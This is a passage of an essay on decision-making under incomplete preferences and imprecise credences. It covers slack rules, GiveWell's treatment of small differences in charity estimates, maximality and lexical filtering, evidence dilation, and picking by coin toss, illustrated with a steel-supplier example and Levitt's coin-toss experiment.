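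Philosophers who allow an agent to leave some options unranked do not usually allow the preferences of the agent with slack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists hold that it should at least be possible to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences without violating the requirements of rationality. One requirement is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers R to Q and Q to P must also prefer R to P. The agent with slack already violates transitivity, and adding preferences would not remove the violation.

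There are several ways to avoid the circle, and they lead to different choices:

| Rule | P or Q | Q or R | P or R | All three available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack of 1.5, comparing pairs | Q | R | P | No stable choice |
| Slack of 1.5 below the best available option | Q | R | P | Q |
| Fixed bands on the main aim (0 to 1.5, 1.5 to 3) | P | R | P | P |
| A fixed bar of 1 on the main aim | Q | Q | P | Q |
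| One unit of the secondary aim worth half a unit of the main aim | P | Q | P | P |

Measuring slack from the best available option, as Miura and colleagues do, gives a definite answer when all three are on offer. The agent chooses Q, because P is best on the main aim, R falls too far behind it, and Q beats P on the secondary aim. But if P is withdrawn, the agent switches from Q to R, even though it was not going to choose P. An agent whose options disappear one at a time could end up much worse on the main aim without ever exceeding its slack. It can prevent this by measuring every later choice from the original best option.

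Fixed bands produce a consistent ranking, but their boundaries are arbitrary. With a boundary at 1.5, options worth 1.49 and 1.51 fall into different bands, while options worth 0 and 1.49 can count as equal. A fixed bar is also consistent, and it makes sense when results above the bar are no more useful than results at it. Otherwise, the agent will give up any amount of utility above the bar for the slightest secondary benefit.

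The final rule in the table, the finite weight, never produces circular preferences, because it gives every option a single number. Wray and colleagues prove that their model can select plans that no fixed set of weights would select, and they count this as a limitation of weights. That may be a fair point when nobody can agree on the weights, but an agent that can say roughly what the secondary aim is worth is safer using a rough weight than using slack.

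### How GiveWell treats small differences

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where to donate, often has to compare programs with similar cost-effectiveness estimates. It expresses each estimate as a multiple of the good done by giving the same amount in cash to poor people. In a 2017 post, GiveWell said it looked for programs whose estimates differed by a factor of at least two to three, and was unsure whether smaller differences were real. The estimates relied on poor data and on subjective judgments, such as how to compare a year of healthy life with a higher income. As an example of the poor data, two respected sources put malaria deaths in Africa in 2015 at 394,000 and about 630,000.

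GiveWell's *Our recommendation to Good Ventures* (2018) explains how it proposed to divide $64 million from a large foundation. These are four of the eight charities on its list:

| Charity | Estimated good per dollar, compared with cash | Assessment of the organization | Recommended grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium | 8.8 | Very strong | $26.6 million |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | 8.3 | Relatively weak | $2.5 million |
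| Against Malaria Foundation | 7.3 | Moderate | $2.5 million |
| Helen Keller International | 7.0 | Strong | $6.5 million |

Every charity on the list received at least $2.5 million, as an incentive to take part in GiveWell's reviews. Helen Keller International was to get $4 million more than the minimum, although two charities that got only the minimum had higher estimates.

GiveWell's *Qualitative Assessments of Top Charities* (2020) says that in theory its recommendations maximize only the improvement in well-being per dollar. The assessments stand in for effects that the model leaves out. For instance, a charity that gives thoughtful answers to questions has probably also thought carefully about where its money will do most good. GiveWell was therefore using the quality of the organization as further evidence about its main aim, not as a secondary aim, so the assessments are not an example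 of slack. The evidence did not have to be very strong. Helen Keller International would overtake the Against Malaria Foundation if the model underrated it by a little over 4 percent relative to that charity, and would overtake the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative if the model underrated it by about 19 percent.

On this account, GiveWell's practice is consistent with Claxton's rule of choosing the option with the higher expected value, because the model's figure is only part of the estimate. A 4 percent lead in a very rough model is weak evidence, which other information can easily outweigh. The danger is that a mere impression of an organization can outweigh it too. GiveWell warns that its indicators may be poor predictors of what they are meant to indicate, and that a good opinion of a charity in one respect may influence its judgment of the charity in other respects.

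GiveWell also avoids the circles that would come from treating every pair of programs within a factor of two as tied. In 2018, it compared the remaining funding needs with a single program, the Malaria Consortium's work in Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Chad. It now uses a fixed bar, which as of May 2026 was six times its benchmark. GiveWell says it uses its estimates mainly to decide whether a program is above the bar, not to rank the programs that are. The bar is not quite strict, since GiveWell's *How we work* (2023) allows it to make a grant slightly below the bar if the case is especially strong in other ways, or decline one slightly above it if the case is especially weak in other ways.

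In its public estimates, GiveWell rounds the cost of saving a life up to the nearest $500, because its models are not precise enough to reliably distinguish costs a few hundred dollars apart. Like any set of fixed bands, this can exaggerate a small difference as well as hide one. For example, costs of $4,000 and $4,010 would appear as $4,000 and $4,500.

Rough estimates alone do not show whether to calculate further. GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* (2011) observes that one could respond to them by investing either more or less in estimation. In its 2020 assessments, GiveWell decides this separately for each factor. It leaves a factor out of the model if nobody could estimate it reasonably, or if gathering the information would take too much time for the difference it would make. But it includes an educated guess about whether a key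 study of deworming would give the same result if repeated, because so much of the estimate for deworming charities depends on the answer.

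## When more calculation may never settle the comparison

GiveWell uses its educated guess about the deworming study as a figure in its model. When the evidence is very thin or conflicting, any single figure can seem arbitrary. Some philosophers think that an agent in this position should not have a precise credence. If they are right, further calculation may never show which option is better, and sometimes it leaves the agent less able to choose.

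### Sets of credences

Suppose the buyer's contract lasts ten years, and the better supplier depends on whether the government will tax imported steel. Without the tax, A is better by 12 units, and with it, B is better by 8. If p is the probability of the tax,

E(D) = 12 × (1 − p) − 8 × p = 12 − 20p.

A is ahead if p is below 60 percent. After reading several forecasts, the buyer thinks any figure from 50 to 70 percent is reasonable and can find no reason to prefer one. One way to represent this belief is with the set of all credences in that range. E(D) then ranges from 2 units in A's favour to 2 units in B's.

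The buyer cannot simply take the supplier with the higher expected utility, because the credences disagree about which one that is. A popular rule for such agents is maximality, which counts A as better than B only if A has the higher expected utility on every credence in the set:

A is better than B if and only if EUₚ(A) > EUₚ(B) for every p in the set.

Under the rule defined in *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023), an agent may take any option that no available alternative beats in this way. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) compares the set to a committee whose members want the same things but disagree about the probabilities. The committee prefers A only if every member does. Here the members disagree about which firm is better, so the buyer may sign with either.

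The suppliers are not tied. If A adds free delivery worth half a unit, E(D) ranges from 2.5 to −1.5 and the members still disagree, so the suppliers fail the small-improvement test for equality. A would have to improve its offer by more than 2 units for every member to prefer it.

### Is imprecision unfinished thinking?

In November 2024, Jim Buhler posted *The ‘Dog vs Cat’ cluelessness dilemma (and whether it makes sense)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. In the dilemma, a billionaire wants to give almost all his wealth to either dog shelters or cat shelters. He asks an adviser which would be better for the world, counting every effect into the distant future. A gift that large would affect economic growth, people's values and perhaps the chance of a world war, mostly in ways nobody could predict. Buhler thinks the adviser should be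 agnostic.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this question differs only in degree from ones people can answer. He doubted that good thinkers who spent some months on it would end up indifferent. He guessed that switching the gift to the better kind of shelter would be worth more than a cent but less than $100, too little to justify the analysis. On this view, imprecise credences are normal for bounded agents. People could narrow them by thinking for longer, perhaps eventually to a single figure, but often leave them wide because the thinking would not be worth the effort. They can still guess where more thought would lead.

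Anthony DiGiovanni thinks some credences should stay indeterminate no matter how long one deliberates. In his view, if the evidence, trustworthy intuitions and general principles of reasoning do not single out a number, choosing one is arbitrary, and it is better to suspend judgment.

Cotton-Barratt offered a test case, a bet that wins $2 if the 20th digit of π is even and loses $1 if it is odd. Someone who has not worked out the digit might start with a range of credences from 0 to 1, knowing that enough calculation would reduce it to one end or the other. That person can still guess that the chances are about even. The bet is then worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average, which seems a good enough reason to take it. The guess can be rough, since the bet is favourable on any credence in an even digit above one third. (The digit is in fact even, whether or not one counts the 3 before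 the decimal point.)

DiGiovanni objected that whoever makes this guess has adopted a precise credence, so the example doesn't show how to act without one. But he accepted that a credence of 50 percent is plausible here, because an ordinary person has no reason to think an odd digit more likely than an even one. He then made the case harder by adding Sally, who has an unexplained gift for guessing whether digits are odd or even. She is right 70 percent of the time overall, about 95 percent when ecstatic, 50 percent when neutral and 10 percent when very sad. Her past guesses were all about the millionth digit or later ones. Today she has won a promotion and had an important flight cancelled, and she guesses that the 20th digit is odd.

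It is hard to know how much weight to give her record, her mood and the unfamiliar task. DiGiovanni thought a range of 40 to 75 percent for "odd" was defensible. Cotton-Barratt answered that he might begin with 30 to 90 percent, reach 40 to 75 after more careful thought, and narrow the range again if he kept thinking. He did not know whether he would end up with 45 to 55 percent, 50 to 70 percent or something else.

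If we apply these ranges to Cotton-Barratt's bet, we can see when narrowing helps:

| Credence that the digit is odd | Expected value of the bet | Verdict of maximality |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 90% | −$0.70 to $1.10 | Take it or leave it |
| 40 to 75% | −$0.25 to $0.80 | Take it or leave it |
| 50 to 70% | −$0.10 to $0.50 | Take it or leave it |
| 45 to 55% | $0.35 to $0.65 | Take it |

Thinking for longer settles the choice only if the whole range ends up on one side of two thirds, where the bet breaks even. Anyone could look up the digit instead of reasoning about Sally, but DiGiovanni meant her as a model for questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as how a gift to cat shelters would affect the distant future.

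### Telling slow progress from none

By the end of the exchange, Cotton-Barratt allowed that some of his range might remain even after endless thought. But he pointed out that people cannot tell whether they are in that position or are just making progress too slowly for more thought to be worthwhile. He was therefore not very interested in whether credences are ultimately indeterminate.

Suppose the buyer's range for E(D) runs from −10 to 10 after one hour of thought, from −3 to 3 after four hours and from −2 to 2 after eight, and then stays the same for another four. There may be nothing more to find, or the tenth forecast in the pile may contain an argument that would settle the matter. The buyer can't tell which from the twelve hours of thought, because they would have gone the same way in either case.

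An agent can sometimes tell where more calculation will lead. Someone who wants a digit of π, for example, can follow a method that is certain to produce it, so the range must eventually narrow to a single value. Nobody has such a method for weighing Sally's promotion against her cancelled flight. Without one, it is harder to justify a guess about where more thought would lead, though the question may still have an answer.

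The two views often agree about when to stop. If the buyer's range has barely moved for hours, another hour of calculation is probably not worthwhile, whether progress is slow or impossible. The views differ about what to do next. Suppose the buyer, if pressed, would put the probability of the tax at 58 percent, which makes E(D) 0.4. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is sometimes sensible to pick a number and use it, so the buyer could sign with A. DiGiovanni would say that the number gives the buyer no real reason to prefer A, and that the buyer may choose B because it is local.

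They may also disagree about which research is worth doing. DiGiovanni warns that studying only the tractable parts of a question is futile if the answer still depends on the intractable ones, but this is too strong as a general rule. Suppose the buyer's files can settle the difference in the suppliers' costs, which the buyer expects to be 0 with a standard deviation of 10 units, while unclear long-term effects could shift the comparison by up to 15 units either way. A complete analysis of the costs would settle the choice only if it showed that one supplier was more than 15 units cheaper, and the chance of that is about 13 percent. The analysis is much less useful than it would be if the long-term effects were known to cancel out, but it could still be worth an hour.

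### The case against always using a best guess

In 2025 DiGiovanni argued more fully against always acting on a best guess. The obvious way to get a best guess from a set of credences is to take a weighted average. *A note against the maximality rule* explains that an agent with a set of credences need not assign these weights, and would have a precise probability if it did. DiGiovanni objects that the agent usually has no better reason for one choice of weights than for another.

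The result of assigning equal weights depends on how one describes the problem. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of any length up to 1. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, a cube has a one-in-two chance of having a side no longer than 1/2. If we treat all face areas as equally likely, the chance is one in four, and for volumes it is one in eight. The buyer faces the same difficulty in deciding whether to average over probabilities of the tax or over the political events that might lead to it.

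Critics argue that since anyone can name a figure when pressed, everyone has a best guess. DiGiovanni replies that the buyer has to choose a supplier, but can do so for other reasons without naming a probability. The critics' best answer is that even a weak hunch is better than nothing. But hunches about unfamiliar questions can be systematically wrong, and DiGiovanni thinks it may be indeterminate whether they are better than chance.

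Experience can decide this for some questions. Skilled forecasters who put precise probabilities on political events do considerably better than chance. DiGiovanni doubts that their success extends to the distant future, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. A buyer whose hunches about earlier contracts were usually right should therefore take similar hunches about the first few years of this one seriously. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting how cat shelters will affect later centuries.

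Another objection is that it is hard to say why the buyer's range should run from 50 to 70 percent rather than from 48 to 72. DiGiovanni concedes that the edges are vague, but argues that a vague range is still less arbitrary than a single number. Under maximality, however, a small change in the edges can change the verdict. If the range ran from 50 to 59 percent, A would be better on every credence. Extending it to 61 percent would leave the buyer with no reason to prefer A, although almost all the credences would still favour it.

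Several writers pressed this point in August 2026, when the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited responses to DiGiovanni's essays. One proposed ignoring a small margin at each end of the set. Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*), imagined an action whose expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from a tiny loss to a gain of a million. Under maximality, the tiny loss is enough to leave the agent without a reason to act. Vinding proposed treating justification as a matter of degree, and suggested comparing the midpoints of the options' ranges as one simple way to measure it.

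A judge of the competition objected that midpoints can make a choice depend on things the choice does not affect. Vinding worked through an example with four credences, on which option A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and option B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's midpoint is 0 and B's is −1, so A is ahead. The ranking reverses if we add something that will happen either way, such as the firm's other business, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on the same credences. A's total then runs from −2 to 0, with a midpoint of −1, and B's runs from −1 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.

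Vinding replied that this may be acceptable because the background changes what the agent should expect overall, and that maximality has worse consequences. But for the buyer, letting an unrelated contract affect the choice between two suppliers would be a serious fault. Averaging the four credences with fixed weights would avoid the problem, but that amounts to adopting a best guess.

A less drastic change is to adopt a rule due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, which Bradley and Steele discuss. It permits an option only if it is best on at least one credence. Suppose A is worth 10 on one credence and 0 on another, B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and a third supplier is worth 4 on both. Maximality permits the third supplier, because neither A nor B beats it on both credences. But on each credence either A or B is better, and tossing a coin between them is worth 5 on both. Levi's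 rule would exclude the third supplier, though it would still permit both A and B.

### Lexical filtering

Another entry from the same week keeps maximality and lets less important values decide what it leaves open. The author calls this lexical filtering. The agent ranks its values and works down the list:

1. On the most important value, it discards every option that some other option beats on every credence.
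2. It does the same with the next value, using only the options that remain.
3. It stops when only one option is left or it has no more values to consult.

In the steel example, neither supplier beats the other on every credence, so the buyer uses the preference for a local supplier and signs with B. Lexical filtering gives a secondary preference much more influence than ordinary lexical priority does, because hard-to-compare options are far more common than exact ties. Unlike an agent with slack, the buyer does not accept an option that is worse on every credence.

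But a series of such choices can lead to a loss of that kind. The author gives an example with three options, two credences and two values:

| Option | Main aim on the first credence | Main aim on the second credence | Second aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| K | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two credences rank J and K differently, and also K and L, so the agent uses its second aim and prefers J to K and K to L. But L is better than J on both credences, so the agent prefers L to J. As with slack, the preferences form a circle. Someone could offer to swap L for K, then K for J, then J for L, with each swap setting the agent's main aim back by 0.1 units. The agent would end up with L again and be 0.3 units worse off on both credences.

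The choice also depends on which options are available. With all three available, the agent discards J because L beats it, and then chooses K over L on the second aim. If L is withdrawn, the agent chooses J instead of K, even though it would not have chosen L.

Lexical filtering also violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if someone would choose an option whether they learned that an event would happen or that it would not, they should choose it without knowing. Suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance that a new port will open but does not know which supplier would benefit. On one credence, A is better by 10 units if the port opens and worse by 2 if it does not. On the other, A is worse by 2 if the port opens and better by 10 if it does not. The buyer also has a lower-ranked preference for B.

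Before any news about the port, A is better by (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 units on both credences, so the buyer chooses A. If the buyer learns that the port will open, A is better by 10 units on one credence and worse by 2 on the other. The comparison is then indeterminate, so the buyer chooses B. The same happens if the buyer learns that the port will not open. The buyer knows in advance that either piece of news would change the choice from A to B, so by the buyer's main aim, it would be worth giving up anything less than 4 units to avoid hearing the news.

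The author does not think these results disqualify the rule. People expect consistency from someone who always chooses for the same reasons, but this agent's reasons change over time. The agent can also avoid the losses by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it. It would never adopt a plan to pay for three swaps, because keeping L is better on both credences.

For bounded agents, the author changes what counts as indeterminate. Such an agent may turn to its next value once it has failed to find a determinate answer on the current one, and it may leave out its least important values if it runs out of computing power. It can also treat searching for new considerations as one of its options. The author admits that choosing complete plans may be too demanding for a bounded agent, which might not think of the series of swaps until it had started paying for them.

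The new meaning also makes it too easy for an agent to turn to its lower-ranked values. An agent may fail to find an answer because there is none, or because it gave up after a minute. In the second case, Academian's advice to keep thinking still applies. The rule needs a separate standard for how hard the agent should look before it moves to the next value.

### Bracketing

An agent could keep its main aim but leave some consequences out of the comparison, instead of turning to another value. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop this idea for people who want to benefit everyone their choices affect. A donor, for example, might be choosing between malaria nets and treats for seriously ill children. The nets would clearly do more for the children concerned, but saving lives would also change the size of the population, and nobody can say confidently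 whether the effects on later generations would be good or bad. Bracketing allows the donor to set those later effects aside and choose the nets.

Bracketing has two versions. In the bottom-up version, the donor sets aside the individual beneficiaries about whom they are clueless. In the top-down version, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom they can say which option is better, and bases the choice on those groups. The bottom-up version has a serious drawback, because it can lead the donor to reject an option that would turn out better whatever happened. Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, though Kollin and colleagues show how an agent making a series of choices can avoid losing value as a result.

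They argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to influence the distant future. Most people think about malaria nets this way, but a donor who adopts bracketing no longer chooses by the total effect on everyone, which was the original aim. Bracketing would not help the buyer in the steel example much, because the uncertainty affects the same firm whichever supplier is better.

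### Paying not to know

Good's theorem guarantees that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent with precise credences. The port example shows that this guarantee can fail for an agent with a set of credences, and the failure does not depend on lexical filtering. Bradley and Steele describe two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 units if it is and losing 1 if it isn't.

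The chance of black is 50 percent however the marbles are divided, because any surplus in one urn matches a shortage in the other. The bet is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit on every credence, and you should take it. If you then learn which urn the coin chose, your credence in black spreads from 50 percent to the whole range from 0 to 100, because that urn might contain anything from no black marbles to ten. Philosophers call this spreading dilation. The bet's expected value now ranges from −1 to 3, so you no longer have a determinate reason to take it. This happens whichever urn you learn about.

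Molinari discusses a case where the hidden fact has nothing to do with the bet. Jack knows whether some statement is true, and you know nothing about it. He paints over a fair coin and labels the sides "true" and "false", putting the correct label on the heads side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50 percent, and a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails has an expected value of $5. If the coin lands with "true" facing up, it landed heads only if the statement is true. Your credence in heads now covers as wide a range as your credence in the statement, and seeing "false" would have had the same effect.

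How much harm dilation does depends on the agent's rule for choosing. A very cautious agent might judge each option by its lowest expected utility in the set. In the urn example, this agent would refuse the bet after learning which urn was chosen, because the bet's lowest expected utility would then be −1 and refusing gives 0. Since it can foresee this, it values learning at 0 and not learning at 1, and would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid learning.

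Every member of the committee would still like to know which urn the coin chose if that member alone could place the bet. A member who thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn would bet if the coin chose that urn and refuse otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 units. Good's theorem holds for each member separately. But the member does not control what the committee will do once its members disagree. By this member's credence, leaving the choice to the committee could be worth as little as −0.5 units, if the committee refused the good bet and took the bad one.

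Under maximality, the agent may either bet or refuse after learning the urn. Learning could therefore be worth anything from −0.5 to 1.5 units by this member's credence, a range that includes the 1 unit from betting in ignorance, less a small payment. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it, which they count in the rule's favour. Lexical filtering does worse, because an agent with even a slight lower-ranked dislike of gambling will refuse the bet once it knows the urn, so it must pay to stay ignorant in order to serve its main aim.

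Molinari defends agents with imprecise credences by redefining what it means to value evidence. These agents still defer to the opinions they would have if they were better informed, even though they may sometimes pay to avoid learning more. This answers the charge that they don't respect evidence, but it doesn't restore the guarantee that gathering evidence before choosing can do no harm.

Calculation can have the same effect as learning the urn. Suppose supplier A will fill the order from one of two factories. Half of the two factories' combined batches are good, but the buyer has no idea how the good ones are divided between them. A is 3 units better than B if the batch is good and 1 unit worse if it is poor, so A's expected advantage is 1 unit on every credence. The buyer could find out which factory will fill the order by spending an hour decoding serial numbers already in the buyer's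 files. A's expected advantage would then range from −1 to 3 across the buyer's credences, leaving no determinate reason to choose A.

The buyer could decide in advance to sign with A whatever the serial numbers reveal. This plan keeps the 1-unit lead on every credence, but the buyer would spend an hour on a result that could not affect the choice. It is better to ask beforehand whether any result would put B ahead on every credence. Here none would, whichever factory the serial numbers reveal, so the buyer should sign with A without checking them.

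## Picking when no reason is left

Sometimes an agent has stopped calculating for good reason, but its estimates are equal or its credences conflict, and no secondary preference favours any option. It must then pick an option without a reason to prefer it. Some philosophers have doubted that this is possible, and some ways of doing it are much worse than others.

### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew the standard distinction in "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, 1977). People choose when they take an option for a reason that favours it over the others. They pick when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have one of them than none. The usual example is picking one can from a row of Campbell's soup in a supermarket. Ullmann-Margalit holds that picking is pervasive, and that modern commercial life would be much harder if people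 tried to choose every time.

The shopper has a reason to take a can, and any can on the shelf would satisfy it, so they do not need a further reason to take a particular one. This answers an old argument that picking is impossible because a rational person acts for reasons and no reason favours one can over its neighbour. Something must still cause the shopper's hand to move to one can and not another, but that cause need not be a reason. On Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's account, the shopper's attention may happen to fall on one can. No other can is more attractive, which leaves no reason to look further, so the shopper takes it.

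Another suggestion is that the agent chooses a method, such as tossing a coin, and lets it select the option. The agent can have good reasons for the method even with no reason to prefer either option. But as Elster (1987) points out in *Taming Chance*, this does not remove picking altogether. Someone must first decide that heads means A and tails means B. They could toss another coin to settle that, but they would then have to assign its sides too, so at some stage they must simply pick. A coin toss is still useful for other reasons, such as showing a rejected supplier that nobody favoured its rival.

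The soup cans are a case of strict indifference, but Elster also allows random selection when an agent cannot rank the options, or when finding the better one would take more effort than it is worth. Weatherson's shopper with the chickpeas is an example of the last case. In such cases a lottery is usually permissible but not required, though Elster thinks a habit of using one may be required because it saves so much deliberation.

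### Descartes's lost travellers

In 1637 Descartes advised travellers lost in a forest to walk as straight as they can in one direction, even if they picked it by chance, and not to change course for slight reasons. They may not arrive where they wanted to go, but they will probably end up somewhere better than the middle of a forest.

Keeping to the chosen direction makes the walk shorter. From the centre of a round forest ten miles across, a straight walk out is five miles in any direction. A traveller who picks a new direction at random after every mile will walk more than 25 miles on average before getting out. Similarly, a buyer who signs with A, has doubts, switches to B and then switches back may lose more than either supplier was worth. But a traveller who sees chimney smoke should turn towards it, because the smoke, unlike a fresh doubt, is a reason to change direction.

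The Austrian social scientist Otto Neurath took up the example in "The Lost Wanderers of Descartes and the Auxiliary Motive", a 1913 essay translated in his *Philosophical Papers 1913–1946* (1983). Descartes had offered the advice for practical life and hoped to reach certainty in theory, but Neurath argued that people run out of insight in both. When two or more options are equally rational, he recommended an "auxiliary motive", which settles what to do without adding a reason to prefer any option. Drawing lots is the purest example. The buyer's liking for local firms would not qualify, because it gives the buyer a reason to prefer B.

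Neurath attacked the alternative, pseudorationalism, which means pretending to have insight where there is none. Suppose the buyer's estimates are equal after four hours, and the buyer adjusts the weights in a spreadsheet until A scores 7.3 and B scores 7.2. This takes longer than tossing a coin and is no more likely to find the better supplier. It also misleads the buyer's colleagues, who may later defend A as the clear winner. Neurath suspected that pseudorationalism and superstition came from the same unconscious urge, and he saw rationalism's "chief triumph in the clear recognition of the limits of actual insight".

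*An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass* (Stoeltzner, 2001) explains that Neurath thought pseudorationalism was wasteful as well as dishonest. Neurath also applied the idea to science. *Otto Neurath 1913–1915* (Stoeltzner, 2001) gives the example of the wave and particle theories of light, where the data did not always favor one theory over the other. A physicist could reasonably toss a coin to decide which theory to work on next. The toss would not be a reason to believe that theory, and treating it as one would be another kind of pseudorationalism.

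Neurath's advice applies only once insight can no longer help us choose. Like lexical filtering, it therefore needs a separate rule for how long to look for reasons before following it.

### Tossing a coin for custody

Jon Elster makes a similar argument about a much more serious decision, child custody, in *Solomonic Judgments* (1987) and also in *Taming Chance*. When divorcing parents both want custody, courts in most Western countries must decide in the child's best interest, which they usually take to mean finding the fitter parent. Elster thinks neglect, abuse or psychiatric illness settles this in a small number of cases. In most others, nobody can establish the probabilities and values needed to say the child would be better off with one parent than the other. He therefore proposes that the court could toss a coin.

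Elster's stronger argument applies even if a court could identify the better parent. A long dispute makes the parents more hostile to each other, which harms the child. Suppose a child would be 10 units better off with one parent than the other, and a full hearing would identify the better parent 60 percent of the time. A coin toss would do so 50 percent of the time, so the hearing improves the child's prospects by 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit on average. If the dispute harms the child by 3 units, the coin toss leaves the child 2 units better off on average.

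Some critics call the proposal callous and an evasion of responsibility. A more practical objection is that it changes how parents bargain. A father who would almost certainly lose a hearing has an even chance with a coin, and could threaten to insist on a toss unless the mother accepts less money. The harm that litigation does is also a reason for any quick procedure, not just a coin toss. A court could spare the child the same harm by always awarding custody to the parent who had done most of the daily care.

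Judges occasionally toss coins. The NZ Herald reported that Carlo Alberto Agnoli, a judge in Trento, Italy, used one to decide where a boy would spend Christmas, because there was no time to convene the tribunal. But in Louisiana, a commission recommended disciplinary action against a judge who merely appeared to decide cases this way. Elster compares that judge to one in Rabelais who hears all the evidence at great length and then rolls dice. Elster thinks people are reluctant to admit that reason cannot settle a question, and so prefer what he calls "the rituals of reason".

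Experiments support him. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, found that people often strongly opposed a coin toss even when they agreed that no decisive argument favoured either side. They objected most in matters of life and death.

People's reluctance to decide by coin toss may have some value. Elster cites the legal scholar John Coons, who argued that if courts could split the difference in doubtful cases, judges would start to find more cases doubtful, because deciding against a decent person is unpleasant. Similarly, a buyer who is free to toss a coin whenever two suppliers look close might stop reading their files carefully.

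### A coin, the first option, the status quo or a rule

For a single exact tie that affects nobody else, every way of picking has the same expected utility, apart from the effort it takes. So the shopper should take the nearest can of soup instead of flipping a coin. The method matters when the agent picks repeatedly, when other people care about the result, or when the tie may not be real.

| Method | Effort | Bias | Fairness | How others could exploit it |
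|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | A few seconds, and agreement on what each side means | None, if the toss is fair | Each option has an equal chance | By rigging the toss |
| Take the first option found | Almost none | Towards whatever is easiest to find | Poor if someone controls the order | By paying for a prominent place |
| Keep the status quo | None at first | Towards what the agent already has | Newcomers never win | By letting quality slip, if the agent never reviews the choice |
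| Follow a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order | Little, once the rule exists | Towards whoever the rule happens to suit | The same party may win every time | By changing whatever the rule depends on |

A fixed rule can look neutral and still be strongly biased. Elster describes a New Jersey court case about jury selection in which officials had sorted names by their fifth letter. This grouped names such as Wiseman and Feldman together, so some panels had many Jewish members and others had many members with Italian names. Similarly, a buyer who settles every tie alphabetically favors suppliers whose names come early in the alphabet, and a supplier could win every tie by changing its name to one that comes first.

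Lotteries avoid this, but a physical lottery can go wrong. In the American draft lottery of 1940, officials drew 2,400 numbers before any from 300 to 600 came up, which would almost never happen by chance. They had not mixed the numbers well enough, and the 1970 lottery had the same fault.

People sometimes use a natural event to break a tie, but someone may be able to predict or influence it. In a story from Herodotus, Darius and his rivals agreed that whoever's horse neighed first would rule Persia. Darius had his horse meet a mare at the agreed place beforehand, and it neighed first. Elster's remedy is for one person to name a past event whose result neither knows, and for the other to say which result means which option. The person who names the event then cannot gain from secretly knowing the result, and nobody can change it.

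Being unpredictable is sometimes an advantage. The Naskapi of Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over a fire and hunt in the direction the cracks indicated. Some anthropologists have suggested that this kept the caribou from learning the hunters' habits, but it is unclear whether it did, or whether that is why the custom survived. For the buyer, tossing a coin can be a disadvantage. If the suppliers know that the buyer tosses a coin whenever their offers are estimated to be within 3 units of each other, neither has much reason to improve its offer by the last 3 units. Tossing a coin only when the estimates are exactly equal avoids this, because any improvement then wins the contract.

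Keeping the status quo is often sensible because switching takes time and money. But the estimates should already include both, so neither can also serve as a tie-breaker. There is also some evidence that people overvalue what they already have.

### What happened when thousands of people tossed a coin

The economist Steven Levitt looked for such evidence in an experiment described in *Heads or Tails* (2021). In January 2013 he opened a website for people who were struggling with a decision. He recruited them mainly through *Freakonomics*, his series of books, blog posts and podcasts, but also through Reddit, the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*. Visitors selected a question, such as whether to quit their job, and said how likely they were to make the change. The site then tossed a virtual coin, where one side usually meant "change" and the other "don't change". About 165,000 people visited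 in a year and made 22,511 usable tosses.

Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later. About 30 percent had named a friend or relative, whom he also surveyed. After two months, 63 percent of those who answered had done what the coin indicated, compared with the 50 percent expected if the coin had no influence.

Those who had made a change were happier than those who had not. But this doesn't show that changing made them happier, since people who quit their jobs differ in many ways from people who stay. The coin gets around this problem because chance alone decided who was told to change. Levitt compared the average happiness of everyone told to change with that of everyone told not to, whether or not they obeyed, and divided the difference by the coin's effect on how many people changed:

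Effect of changing = difference in happiness / difference in the proportion who changed.

Among people facing important decisions, being told to change raised the proportion who had done so six months later by 11.2 percentage points. The group told to change was also about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale, so the estimated effect of changing is 0.24 / 0.112, or about 2.15 points.

| Result | After two months | After six months |
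|---|---|---|
| Coin's effect on changing, important decisions | 11 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Coin's effect on changing, less important decisions | 36 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Estimated effect of changing on happiness, important decisions | 0.55 (not statistically significant) | 2.15 |
| Estimated effect of changing on happiness, less important decisions | −0.07 (not statistically significant) | −0.08 (not statistically significant) |

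If people who cannot decide are indifferent between their options, those who change should be no happier on average than those who don't. Random errors in their estimates would not alter this, because they would favour staying as often as leaving. An average gain of two points suggests that people who thought they were undecided about a job or a relationship had systematically overvalued keeping it, and so had reason to change even though the options seemed tied.

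Participants were also slower to change than they had predicted. On average they had given themselves a 42 percent chance of changing, but fewer than 40 percent had changed after two months. The gap disappeared by six months.

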